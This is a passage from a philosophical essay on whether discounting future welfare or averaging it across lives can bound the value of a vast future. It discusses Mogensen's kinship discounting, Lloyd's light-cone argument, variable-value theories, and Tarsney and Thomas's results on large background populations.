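Caney compares when a person lives with race and gender, which also have no bearing on what people deserve or need. The philosopher Gregory Kavka compared it with place, since few people think that someone's suffering matters less because it happens far away. The argument does not rely on utilitarianism, although Nordhaus traced Stern's position to the British utilitarian tradition. Caney rejects utilitarianism, as did John Rawls, who also saw no grounds for pure time preference.

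Parfit supports the second premise in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he considers six arguments for discounting and rejects them all as justifications for the usual practice. Wealth, probability and family ties tend to change over time, but not at a fixed rate and not always in the same direction. If one of them matters, we can take it into account directly.

The third premise may affect more people than it seems to, because members of different generations are alive at the same time, as Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out. With a 3% discount rate and 25 years between generations, a 50-year-old's lifetime welfare counts about twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. This result depends on adding up welfare over whole lifetimes. A planner who considers only welfare from now on gives equal weight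 to everyone alive at a given moment, although more of young people's welfare will fall in heavily discounted years.

The first premise is the most vulnerable. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, Mogensen (2022) considers whether partiality could justify discounting. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but does not believe other people have a lower moral status or that everyone ought to put her first. His reason is agent-relative, meaning it depends on his relationship to her. People could also have agent-relative reasons to favour those who live nearer to them in time.

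This is a good reply to Caney if the question is what people may do. It doesn't answer a similar argument about the value of outcomes, because the world is no better when the happy person is Mogensen's wife than when she is a stranger's wife. Philosophers and economists have often misunderstood each other on this point. Kelleher (2017) argues in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics* that economists need not accept the methodological commitment that the standard philosophical criticism attributes to them. As Mogensen explains it, an economist's value function can represent what the present generation has reason to do, and need not be an impartial measure of how good outcomes are.

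### Inferring a discount rate from behaviour

Many economists would prefer not to choose δ on ethical grounds. People, markets and governments reveal how they trade off the present against the future, and an economist who advises a democracy may feel that she should not overrule them. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* finds, however, that economists were traditionally sceptical of people's time preferences and have only recently given them much importance.

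Kelleher distinguishes two kinds of ranking that economists produce with the same formula. Some economists, including Stern and Partha Dasgupta, choose δ and η on ethical grounds because they want to know which future is better. Others want a ranking that reflects the values of the population concerned. David Anthoff and colleagues, for example, used interest rates, inflation and economic growth to infer the values of δ and η that democratic governments act on. Kelleher argues that the two projects are compatible. If governments act as though δ is 1%, that shows what their priorities are without settling whether those priorities are right.

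Inferring δ from interest rates is also difficult because different values can fit the same data. If the interest rate is 5% and consumption grows by 2% a year, the Ramsey equation holds with a δ of 1% and an η of 2, but also with a δ of 3% and an η of 1. The weights these two cases give to welfare a thousand years from now differ by a factor of nearly 500 million. Economists need further evidence, such as differences between countries, to separate the two parameters.

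Interest rates have a better-founded role in models that look for efficient outcomes, in which nobody could get more of what they prefer without someone else getting less. Kelleher describes how such models set a pollution tax. Economists estimate how much future people would pay for cleaner air and convert that sum into today's money. At 3% interest, $100 in fifty years is worth about $23 now, because $23 invested today would grow to $100 by then. Kelleher thinks that philosophers' usual criticisms of discounting do not apply to this use of it. But economists are discounting money here, not welfare, and these models do not require comparing one person's welfare with another's.

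A preference for earlier welfare could matter in itself under preference utilitarianism, which holds that someone's life goes better when they get what they want, including getting it sooner if they are impatient. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) argues that this gives individual impatience some weight, even if it is irrational, but that the argument does not extend to trade-offs between generations, which involve different people. A theory that respects preferences would also have to include those of someone born in 2200, who has no wish for their welfare to count less than ours.

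### Frederick's survey

In 2003 the psychologist Shane Frederick published a survey that both sides now cite. He asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one a hundred years from now, and 64% said the two were equally bad. He also asked people to choose between a policy that would save 300 lives in the present generation and one that would save 100 in each of three generations. Any positive discount rate favours the first policy, but 80% chose the second.

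Other questions produced the opposite pattern. Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Respondents also chose between two programmes. The first would save 55 people now and 105 in 25 years, and the second would save 100 now and 50 in 25 years. Of the respondents, 54% preferred the second, although it saves ten fewer lives. That choice makes sense if a life saved in 25 years counts for less than 82% of a life saved now, which means a discount rate above 0.8% a year.

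Caney cites the 64% and 80% results as evidence that people do not discount the future as readily as economists assume. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, objects that the respondents who called the two deaths equally bad were judging outcomes and might still believe that we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier death. Those who spread the 300 lives over three generations may have cared about equality between generations more than about time. Lloyd concludes that, on balance, the survey supports the view that many people discount.

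The answers are consistent with discounted duties, as Lloyd says. But on his reading, most respondents gave time no weight in the only question directly about how bad two deaths were. The survey therefore gives little support for a bound on value.

The other results are also hard to interpret. Frederick worried that asking people to trade lives now against lives later might suggest that they should discount. Respondents may also have doubted that a programme would save anyone a century from now. Someone who gave it a 31% chance of working would ask for about 324 lives even with no pure time preference.

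### Partiality towards nearer generations

Mogensen calls his proposal "discounting for kinship". The next generation is made up of our children, nephews and nieces, and the one after that is made up of our grandchildren and their cousins. Common-sense morality permits people to favour their own children strongly over strangers, and their grandchildren somewhat less strongly. If partiality weakens as family ties become more distant, the present generation can give each later generation a little less weight than the one before. Stern, who otherwise rejected pure discounting, called this the "only ethical argument for positive δ" that has some force.

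One of Parfit's two objections to using kinship to defend a standard discount rate was that special relationships make no difference to whether we may inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one, but would find this much harder to justify if the one were their own child.

Parfit's other, stronger objection is that kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so it can never justify caring less about a distant descendant than about a stranger alive today. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, people living 500 years from now have a weight of 1/1,710. To justify that by kinship, we would have to value one of our own people more than 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks would be excessive "clan loyalty". The discount rate therefore has to fall towards zero, so that the weight levels off.

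Mogensen also needs to explain how a whole generation can be partial towards the next, since most future people will not be the descendants of any given person. He imagines two mothers who each have a child drowning, alongside a stranger. They can save two of the three, but only by working together. Together the mothers have most reason to save their two children, even though neither has any special reason to save the other's child. In the same way, humanity as a whole may have most reason to help the next generation, which consists of its children.

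Parfit's constraint still applies from this collective point of view, even though no one alive today counts as a stranger. Mogensen credits this point to Alex Dietz. We could have discovered human beings living on other planets, and the fact that we haven't is no reason to care less about our descendants. In the 2019 version of the paper, Mogensen suggests that, setting aside the risk of extinction, the weight of future welfare should never fall below 1/500.

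A floor of 1/500 does not prevent a very large future from outweighing the present. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill estimated that settling 0.01% of the Milky Way's solar systems for a billion years, each with Earth's present population, would produce 10²⁴ people. Even at 1/500 each, they would count for as much as 250 billion times the number of people alive now. Mogensen accepts that large future populations could still dominate decisions about investment, and that present people may have to make very great sacrifices for them. Arrow calculated that, without discounting, people might have to save at least two thirds of their income, and discounting for kinship does not rule that out.

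Much of this partiality is also optional. A parent may buy a child an expensive present instead of buying a cheap one and giving the difference to a charity for children in extreme poverty, but nobody would criticise a parent who chose the charity. Mogensen concludes that morality requires some discounting for kinship but permits much more. A generation that did not use this permission and worked for the distant future would not be mistaken about how much that future was worth.

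### Overlapping light cones

Lloyd defends the stronger claim that closeness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. In his main example, Bunker, a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker has access to two missile launchers. A missile from one will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days. A missile from the other will destroy a town in seventy years, when 6,000 people will live there. She can disable only one.

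Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should save the 5,000. A constant discount rate above about 0.26% a year supports that choice, because the later town has only 20% more people. These conversations were informal, and Lloyd does not report how many people disagreed.

Ramsey and Pigou might say that the future town is harder to picture. Psychologists have found that people imagine their own future pleasures and pains as less intense than present ones. Lloyd replies that in Bunker we are comparing two groups of strangers, and we can stipulate that little will change in seventy years, so that both are equally easy to imagine. He also cites a study by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews in which people who were more impatient about their own affairs discounted the effects of public policy less. This suggests that personal impatience and the discounting of policy effects have different causes.

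A different bias, caring less about outsiders, could still explain the intuition. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* describes distant generations as "the ultimate outgroup" because they can neither reward nor punish us. The residents of a future town may seem like outsiders even when we can picture them clearly.

Lloyd uses physics to explain why time should matter. An event's future light cone contains everything that a signal from that event could reach without travelling faster than light. Lloyd calls a person's future light cone her *region of moral concern*, since nobody can have a duty to influence an event outside it. Many events over the next seventy years lie both in the region of the woman in the bunker today and in the regions of the first town's residents five days from now. The second town's residents will come too late to influence those events. Lloyd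 argues that sharing the burden of influencing the same events creates a bond, somewhat like friendship or shared nationality, that strengthens the duty to help.

Lloyd also uses the geometry to answer Kavka's comparison with space. If two people need rescue at the same time in different places, their light cones overlap equally with the rescuer's, because one overlap mirrors the other. Distance in space therefore makes no difference to the duty to save.

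Lloyd admits that he has no general definition of the degree of overlap, partly because spacetime may be infinite. One natural measure is the share of reachable galaxies that two people can both affect. By Ord's figures, about 20 billion galaxies are reachable and each year of delay reduces that number by about three, or roughly 210 over seventy years. The woman in the bunker and the residents of the later town can therefore affect the same galaxies, except for about one in a hundred million. Lloyd could count only events on Earth over the next few decades, but he would need a reason to leave out the rest of the light cone.

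Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that shared burdens create duties of this kind. In one of their cases, George can rescue either his daughter Judy or his ex-wife Jane from a fire. George and Jane have renounced any special duties to each other, but they share duties to their children, dog and maid. If shared burdens strengthened the duty to save, George might have to save Jane instead of Judy. Lloyd avoids this result because his theory concerns the events that people could possibly influence, whatever duties they actually have.

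Beard and Kaczmarek use their other case against that appeal to possibility. People alive today might have owned slaves, and would then have owed reparations, a duty that later generations would not have shared. Beard and Kaczmarek think it absurd that this merely possible guilt should strengthen people's duties to one another. Lloyd has a reasonable answer, since his theory depends on what people can still influence, not on what they might have done. But he has not explained why strangers acquire a bond just because they can influence the same events.

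Another awkward consequence of Lloyd's theory is that closeness in time would strengthen our duties to adults but not to infants or most animals. Infants and most animals are not moral agents, so on his account they have no region of moral concern to share with a rescuer.

### Why Lloyd's discount function levels off

Lloyd rejects exponential discounting. At a rate of 1% a year, saving one person today would take priority over saving a billion people about 2,100 years from now. A lower rate only postpones that date. Lloyd finds this extremely implausible at any date, and concludes that the discount function must approach some level above zero. The light-cone argument leads to the same conclusion. Everyone has a general duty to save others from death, and closeness in time only adds to it, so the general duty still applies to people in the far future.

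Under a function of this shape, priorities can reverse as time passes. Suppose the weight of a life saved t years from now is 0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.01t), and we can save either 100 people at one date or 120 people fifty years later. If the earlier date is now, the total weights are 100 and about 96, so we should save the 100. If the earlier date is 500 years away, the totals are about 50 and 60, so we should plan to save the 120. But when that date arrives, people who apply the same function will want to save the 100 instead.

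Lloyd thinks this is acceptable for duties, because relationships also change. Suppose a man sets up a charity to support a museum that displays the discoveries of his wife, an archaeologist. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. He has a reason now to bind the charity to the museum for good, even though he will later have a stronger reason to fund cancer research. Mogensen makes a similar point about societies. Later generations are different people with different loyalties, so nobody is inconsistent if their priorities differ from ours.

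How much discounting matters in practice depends on where the discount function levels off. Lloyd uses a cost of $3,500 for saving a life through malaria prevention and a low estimate of $7 for adding one expected future life by reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology. A $3,500 donation would then save one person soon or add 500 expected lives, nearly all in the distant future. If the function levels off somewhat below 1/500, which Lloyd finds plausible, the donor should choose malaria prevention.

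This conclusion depends on how many people the future could contain. If the expected number of future lives were a million times larger than the estimate assumes, the floor would have to be below one in 500 million. Whatever floor we choose, a large enough future will outweigh the present.

### One-way causation and fair shares of care

Beard and Kaczmarek reject Lloyd's appeal to shared burdens but keep his focus on causation. People alive now can help future people, who cannot help them in return. Someone who lives later can receive help from contemporaries and from everyone who came before. If everybody gave equal weight to all the people they could affect, later people would receive more care in total. Beard and Kaczmarek think people should receive equal shares of care, and that people alive now should therefore concentrate more on one another.

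Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate the idea with a mining accident. Miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, and rescuers can pass through a narrow tunnel from A to B but not back. Rescuers in either shaft can therefore help the miners in B, but only rescuers already in A can help the miners there. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that a rescuer in A should care more about the miners in A. Failing to save a miner is also worse if only one other person could do it than if 199 others could.

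In another version, a miner who is climbing out passes several trapped colleagues. She could free them more easily than people on the surface could, but it seems unfair to leave all the work to her. Beard and Kaczmarek think the present generation is in a similar position, which turns Arrow's worry about excessive sacrifice into a claim about fairness. The present generation can often help the future easily, by making investments that grow, but they think it should not have to do more than its share just because it can help more efficiently.

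The cases are persuasive as long as other rescuers are likely to act. If all the potential rescuers in shaft B refuse to help, the miners there are no better off for having had more of them. Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work. It matters most for harms that only the present generation can prevent, most clearly extinction in the near future, which would leave nobody to help later.

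Beard and Kaczmarek argue that discounting need not weaken the case for preventing extinction by much. It greatly reduces the importance of small improvements to a distant future, such as a 0.01% gain in welfare 100,000 years from now. It also undermines what they present as Nick Bostrom's argument from "astronomical waste", that settling space sooner would justify almost any sacrifice. But whether humanity has any future at all makes a much larger difference. They conclude that a time preference would make survival more important relative to maximising total future welfare.

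That conclusion is plausible if the discounting is mild. However, Beard and Kaczmarek also suggest using long-term interest rates to judge when it is fair to ask present people to pay for future benefits. At 3% a year, a benefit 500 years away would have to be about 2.6 million times as large as its cost. For a constant flow of benefits, roughly the next 150 years would account for 99% of the discounted total. Preventing extinction would still matter a great deal for the people alive in those years, but the millions of years afterwards would add almost nothing to what anyone could fairly ask present people to pay.

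### From duties to the value of outcomes

Discounting can bound the value of the future only if it makes later welfare contribute less to how good an outcome is. But Lloyd explicitly defends a claim about duties, and Mogensen defends one about agent-relative reasons. Beard and Kaczmarek say it would be absurd to think that present welfare is simply better than future welfare. Someone can accept all three defences and still believe that 6,000 deaths in seventy years are worse than 5,000 deaths next week. So these defences do not change the value of any future on the scale that Moorhouse and MacAskill build from gambles.

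One could try to turn the duties into values by saying that an outcome is better *relative to us* when it benefits people nearer to us in time. This still wouldn't bound value on Lloyd's and Mogensen's theories, because a discount function with a positive floor gives an endless future an infinite total. It would also make the ranking of outcomes change over time. In the example with 100 and 120 lives, saving the 120 would be better today and worse in 500 years, although neither outcome had changed. It is easy to accept that generations have different loyalties, but much harder to accept that the better of two outcomes depends on the date.

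Exponential discounting avoids these reversals because the relative weight of two dates never changes. The best available case for applying it to value itself would probably combine Koopmans's theorem, which would supply the exponential form, with evidence about people's preferences, which would supply a rate high enough to matter. But the preferences show only how people choose, and the combination would still not limit how much could exist at any one time.

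Exponential discounting of value also implies that past welfare was worth more than the same amount of welfare today. If each year's delay reduces the value of welfare by about 1%, a toothache in the year 1026 was about 22,000 times as bad as an equally painful one in 2026, and one in the year 26 was nearly 500 million times as bad. No decision depends on these comparisons, because nobody can change the past. But anyone who thinks the discount rate measures how much welfare is really worth has to accept them or explain why discounting should start only from the present.

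## Averaging welfare instead of adding it

With discounting, a larger population at any one date still adds proportionally more value. Averaging removes this reward for numbers. As Tarsney and Thomas define it, average utilitarianism gives a world in which n people ever live, with lifetime welfare w₁ to wₙ, the value

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)/n

If nobody else exists anywhere, average utilitarianism assigns the same value, 8, to a billion lives at welfare 8 and to a trillion lives at welfare 8. On total utilitarianism, the trillion lives are a thousand times as valuable.

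Under averaging, a civilisation alone in the universe would gain nothing by filling more galaxies with equally good lives. The assumption that it is alone matters because a large population elsewhere would make averaging behave much more like a linear theory. If it is alone, averaging goes further than the intuition that one solar system is nearly enough. It implies that one person with a welfare of 8.1 is better than ten billion people at 8. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, calls this implication "Minimalism" and lists it among the standard objections to averaging.

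### When an average has a ceiling

An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. If no life could have welfare above some maximum M, no world could have a value above M, and the ceiling claim would be true. If there is no maximum to the welfare of a single life, there is no maximum to the average either.

Suppose a trillion people have lives at 8, and one more person has a life so long or so intense that its welfare is 10¹⁵. The average is then about 1,008, and more than 99% of it comes from that one life. Hurka (1982) points out in *Average Utilitarianisms* that the exceptional life need not be very good at any moment. Someone who lives for 200,000 years at 0.01 units a year, barely better than nothing, has a lifetime welfare of 2,000, twice that of someone who lives for 100 years at 10 units a year.

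Averaging could even make value linear in resources. If one mind could use the energy of many stars, and its welfare grew in proportion to that energy, the best use of the affectable universe would be to support a single mind. Doubling the available resources would then double the best achievable average.

A ceiling therefore requires a limit on the value of each life as well as averaging across lives. Biology and physics may limit how much welfare one being can have, but that supports only the physical claim. To get the ceiling claim, we could apply a bounded function to each life's welfare before averaging. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, note that under such a cap some enormous gains to people who are already very well off would have no moral value. They expect many people to dislike this, though some may find it plausible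 in its own right.

### Lives, moments and generations

The definition above adds up welfare within each life and then averages across lives. Hurka describes six theories that differ in whether they add or average across people and across times, and in which step comes first. The table applies three kinds of average to three possible histories. The number of people in each generation does not affect any of the figures.

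| What the theory averages | One generation, living 100 years at 10 a year | Twenty successive generations, each living 100 years at 1 a year | One generation, living 2,000 years at 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare per life | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Welfare of those alive each year, summed over years | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Welfare per year of life | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging per life ranks the history with 2,000-year lives highest and the one with twenty generations lowest. Summing yearly averages ranks those two equally and the short, happy history lowest. Averaging per year of life ranks the short, happy history highest. It is the only one of the three methods that ignores duration, so it sets an upper limit on the value of a history whenever there is a limit to how good a year can be. The sum of yearly averages has no upper limit even then, because history could always go on for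 longer.

The choice also affects who should live. Hurka imagines a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units a year and one man enjoys 900. If we sum yearly averages, his death improves the outcome, because he lowers the average in every year he survives. If we average per life, his death makes things worse, because his life stays in the count and its total falls. But averaging per life can imply that adding very good lives makes things worse. If past lives contained 100,000 units each and all future lives would contain 90,000, it implies that it would be better for humanity to die out, even though Hurka puts the best lives today at only 1,000 units.

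Hurka also raises a theoretical objection, adapted from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Adding up welfare across people is formally like adding it up across times, so anyone who averages in one case and sums in the other needs to explain the difference. Averaging in both cases removes the asymmetry but creates a worse problem. If someone has enjoyed 1,000 units of welfare a year and now faces years at 900, averaging within each life first implies that her immediate death would improve the outcome, because the further years would lower her average.

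Grill tries to keep the attractions of averaging by grouping people by year of birth. He calculates the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each year, then adds up these averages. An early death doesn't raise the total merely by removing someone from an average, and humanity's survival has value. But the total has no ceiling, because it can keep growing with the number of years. Grill calculates that five billion years at an average of 1, which is close to neutral, would match five million years at 1,000.

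Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, give a seemingly decisive counterexample to Grill's theory. Suppose two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in the first period, and one with welfare 11 is born in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, for a total of 37. Now suppose the person with welfare 21 is born in the second period instead, and everyone's welfare is lower by 1. The averages become 30 and 15, for a total of 45. The theory ranks the second outcome higher, even though it contains the same three people and all of them are worse off.

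### Totals for small populations, averages for large ones

Many people think that an extra happy person matters a great deal when there are ten people and hardly at all when there are a hundred billion. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposed principles to capture this thought. As Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, recount, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng then gave a fully specified version. These variable-value theories multiply average welfare by a function of population size:

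V = (average welfare) × g(n)

The function g rises more and more slowly as n grows, and approaches a limit. One example is g(n) = kn/(n + k), where k is 10 billion. If everyone's welfare is 8, a billion people have a value of 7.3 billion and two billion people have 13.3 billion, so the second billion adds almost as much as the first. A trillion people have a value of 79.2 billion and two trillion have 79.6 billion, so the second trillion adds only 0.4 billion. At this level of welfare, no population could have a value above 80 billion.

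As with simple averaging, the theory limits total value only if the welfare of a single life is limited. Whether it supports the small-share claim depends on k. If k is 10 billion, a population of 90 billion achieves 90% of the value possible at any given level of welfare, and demographers estimate that more than 90 billion people have already lived. If k were 10³⁰, value would increase almost linearly with population size for any population we could hope to create.

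Spears and Stefánsson suggest a way to choose the constant. They ask us to imagine a vast future in which most lives are much better than ours, and to consider whether the world would be worse if it also contained one happy professor from a rich country today. They think almost everyone will say no. But the professor lowers the average, so a variable-value theory can imply this answer only if an additional life still adds substantial value at that population size.

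They use the function g(n) = 1 − e^(−n/α), where a larger α brings the theory closer to total utilitarianism. In their example, α must be at least 2.35 trillion. They compare 10 billion excellent lives with a larger population of lives only 1% as good. Under total utilitarianism, the larger population is better once it exceeds 1 trillion people. Under their theory with α at 2.35 trillion, it is better once it reaches 1.30 trillion. Anyone who finds the first conclusion repugnant should presumably object to the second.

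This value of α would still support the small-share claim. About 11 trillion lives would secure 99% of the possible value at a given level of welfare, which is very few compared with the 10²⁴ people who might live in a small part of the Milky Way. But α depends on how many people Spears and Stefánsson assume will live. With their function, adding a life at welfare w to n lives with average W does not make a large population worse if

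w/W ≥ 1 − (n/α)/(e^(n/α) − 1)

The right-hand side depends only on the ratio of n to α. If the professor's life is half as good as the average, α must be at least 0.8 times the population. In a future with 10²⁴ people, α would have to be about 8 × 10²³, and reaching half of the maximum would take more than 10²³ people. No fixed α can preserve the judgement about the professor in every future. A defender of the small-share claim has to say that the professor's life makes things slightly worse if the world is large and good enough.

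### The case for averaging

The best-known reason to average is to avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Averaging ranks the excellent lives higher, however large the other population is. Bossert and colleagues note that the variable-value theories described above avoid the conclusion if and only if g is bounded.

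The wish to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion concerns the trade-off between the quality and the number of lives, not the value of the future. Averaging is also not the only way to avoid it. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that a critical-level theory does so too if its critical level is above that of a life barely worth living, and such a theory has no ceiling. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* that we should give up the intuition against the conclusion, because the theories designed to respect that intuition have even more counterintuitive consequences.

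Another argument for averaging is based on the choice a self-interested person would make between worlds from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who she would be. If she has an equal chance of being anyone in the world she picks, her expected welfare is that world's average. She would be indifferent between a world of a billion people and a world of a trillion if everyone in both had a welfare of 8.

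That result assumes she will exist whichever world she picks. Suppose instead that she is one of a trillion possible people and that never existing counts as 0. In the world with a billion people, she has a one in a thousand chance of existing, so her expected welfare is 0.008. In the world with a trillion people, she is sure to exist, so it is 8. Her expected welfare is now proportional to total welfare, and the same argument supports total utilitarianism. The veil of ignorance therefore cannot settle whether additional lives add value unless we first decide whether the chooser is sure to exist.

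Grill's less technical reason is that a huge total may mean that people are flourishing or only that there are very many of them, whereas a high average shows that a population is doing well as a whole. He thinks that the number of future people seems unimportant to many of us as long as humanity continues and lives are rich and varied. Tarsney and colleagues agree that such intuitions are common but doubt that averaging captures them. They argue that if adding an unexceptional life is neutral, it should be neutral across a range of welfare levels. On Grill's theory, however, adding a life is good if its welfare is slightly above the average for its year of birth and bad if it is slightly below.

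### Adding miserable lives

If the only person in the world has a life of torment at −100, adding a million people at −99 raises the average to about −99, so averaging implies that creating a million tormented people improves the world. Variable-value theories avoid this implication for small populations, where they behave like adding welfare, but not for large ones. With k at 10 billion, a trillion lives at −100 have a value of about −990 billion, and adding another trillion at −90 raises that value to about −945 billion.

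A defender could average only the good lives and add up the bad ones. Grill takes a step in this direction, since he applies his theory only to potential future lives with positive welfare. But the value of the future would then have an upper bound but no lower bound, and almost any large future would be worse than a small one. Imagine a trillion people, of whom one in a million has welfare of −10 and the rest have welfare of 8. The happy lives would add 8 to the value of this world, and the miserable ones would subtract 10 million.

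Averaging can also favour adding miserable lives over adding good ones when the existing average is high. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 10. Adding five people at −10 lowers the average to about 9.0, while adding 100 people at 5 lowers it to 7.5, so adding the five miserable lives is better by the averaging standard. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this implication the Sadistic Conclusion.

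One reply is that averaging counts both additions as making the world worse, so it never recommends creating the miserable people if we could leave the population alone. This is correct, but the underlying problem is that adding 100 good lives counts as making the world worse at all. Greaves finds it puzzling that extra people could make the world worse when they are glad to be alive and harm no one.

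A better reply is that most rival theories face the same problem. Bossert and colleagues consider theories that value n people, all at welfare a, by multiplying a − γ by a function of n that never decreases, where γ is a fixed reference level. This class includes total, average, variable-value and critical-level theories. They also assume, roughly, that adding enough people at one level of welfare makes the world about as good as if everyone were at that level. They prove that any theory in the class that meets this condition and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion. The objection therefore weakens the case for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, but doesn't count against averaging in particular.

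The theorem does not apply to a theory that the philosopher Theodore Sider described in 1991, because the theory violates the extra condition. Among people with positive welfare, it gives full weight to the best-off person and less to each one below, with weights of 1, 1/r, 1/r² and so on, where r is slightly above 1. Adding a good life never makes the outcome worse. Because the weights have a finite sum, increasing the number of good lives cannot raise value without limit. But the theory favours the better off. In Greaves's example, Jim has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 20, and moving 40 units from Jim to Bob makes the outcome worse. Sider presented the theory only to show that the combination is possible.

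The economist John Quiggin objects in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* that Parfit's counterexamples rely on intuitions about situations that could not exist in an actual polity. Setting such situations aside may be reasonable in political philosophy, but it is less help to someone who wants to use averaging to compare one solar system with billions of galaxies, since no polity has faced that choice either.

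### Doubts about whether anyone else exists

Tarsney (2023), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, raises an objection that depends on uncertainty. No single act can change the average welfare of a huge population by much. Even if only mammals have welfare, Tarsney estimates that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁸ of them have lived in the past 66 million years, so giving one of them an extra unit of welfare raises the average by at most about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. But if you are the only being who exists, as solipsism holds, an extra unit for you raises the average by 1.

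Tarsney imagines an average utilitarian called Ava who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion. She thinks that if solipsism is false, there are 10¹⁸ beings with welfare. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units each to a thousand others. Helping the others raises average welfare by 10⁻¹² if they exist and by nothing if they don't. Taking the unit raises it by 10⁻¹⁸ if others exist and by 1 if they don't, for an expected gain of about 10⁻⁹. Taking the unit is therefore a thousand times better in expectation, although Ava is almost certain that it does far less good.

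Variable-value theories reduce the problem but don't remove it. In Tarsney's example, g levels off at about a billion times its value for one person, and at least 10²² beings exist if solipsism is false. The theories still imply that people should give their own interests at least 10,000 times as much weight as anyone else's.

Tarsney shows that the problem remains even if we ignore probabilities as small as one in a billion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that 10²⁰ beings will ever live and a 99% chance that 10⁵⁰ will. A given improvement in welfare changes the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller world, so even at 1% probability that world gets about 10²⁸ times as much weight in her decisions. Under averaging, small populations therefore dominate a choice even when they are unlikely, just as small chances of enormous populations can dominate it under total utilitarianism.

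Another way out is to change how averaging handles risk. Teruji Thomas suggested dividing expected total welfare by expected population size, which prevents small worlds from dominating. However, Tarsney gives a case with two equally likely states in which this rule prefers an option that is certain to turn out worse:

| Option | First state | Second state | Score on Thomas's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
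| A | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 19 |
| B | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 12 |

Option B has the higher average in both states, but the rule prefers A.

*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* instead appeals to the self-indication assumption, a principle for reasoning about one's own existence that multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies. If all 10¹⁸ beings count as observers, Ava's probability for solipsism falls from one in a billion to about one in 10²⁷. The expected gain from selfishness is then about 10⁻¹⁸, and helping others is a million times better.

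The reply works because multiplying by the number of observers cancels the division by population size that caused the problem. But the assumption favours larger populations without limit, so anyone who gives some probability to an infinite population will become almost certain of it. In an infinite population, helping any finite number of people leaves the average unchanged, so averaging would give Ava no reason to prefer one option over the other.

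## Why a large population elsewhere makes bounded theories behave linearly

If humanity is alone in the universe, averaging implies that a small, happy civilisation can achieve nearly as much as a huge one. But humanity may share the universe with a far larger population that it cannot affect. It could then change the average only slightly, and within that narrow range each extra good life would count for almost as much as the one before. Tarsney and Thomas call the lives that a choice leaves unchanged the *background population*. They prove that when this population is large enough, averaging and many related theories rank options as a linear theory would.

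### Averaging against a large background

Suppose B lives with an average welfare of b already exist, and we add n lives at welfare w. Total welfare rises from Bb to Bb + nw, so the new average is (Bb + nw)/(B + n). Subtracting the old average gives the change:

n(w − b)/(B + n)

When B is much larger than n, the denominator barely changes as n grows, so the change in the average is nearly proportional to n. With a background of a trillion lives at welfare 5, adding a billion lives at welfare 8 raises the average by 0.002997, and adding two billion raises it by 0.005988, which is 1.998 times as much.

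If we reverse the sizes, the effect vanishes. With a background of only a billion lives at 5, adding a trillion lives at 8 raises the average by 2.997, and adding two trillion raises it by 2.9985. The second trillion adds almost nothing because the average cannot rise by more than w − b, which is 3 here. The average rises by half of that maximum when the new lives equal the background in number, and by 90% of it when they outnumber the background nine to one. Carl Shulman drew attention to this pattern on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2014), before Tarsney and Thomas proved their general results.

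When B is large, averaging comes to resemble a linear theory, the critical-level theory with its level at b. The formula's numerator, n(w − b), is the value that theory would give to the new lives. The denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the numerator.

For example, suppose we can add either four billion lives at 6 or one billion lives at 8. With no background, averaging favours the smaller, happier group. With a large background averaging 5, the four billion lives contribute 4 billion units above the critical level and the one billion contribute 3 billion, so averaging favours the larger group. Tarsney and Thomas give an exact threshold for this switch. Let X be the option that the critical-level theory ranks higher and Y the other option, with sizes x and y and critical-level values V(X) and V(Y). Averaging is certain to agree that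 X is better once the background exceeds

(x·V(Y) − y·V(X))/(V(X) − V(Y))

In the example this is 8 billion lives. With exactly 8 billion people at 5, both options give an average of 5.33.

### Which theories converge

Tarsney and Thomas distinguish two kinds of convergence. In *ordinal* convergence, whenever the linear theory ranks one option above another, the original theory does too, provided the background is large enough. In *cardinal* convergence, the two theories also come to agree on the relative sizes of differences in value. Cardinal convergence matters for gambles because expected value depends on the size of these differences.

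Both definitions allow the required background size to vary with the options, so no single size is enough for every choice. The results also assume that the total population is finite, and that the background's average welfare, or its whole welfare distribution, stays fixed as the background grows.

| Theory | What it resembles with a large background | What has to stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | A critical-level theory with its level at the background average | Average welfare |
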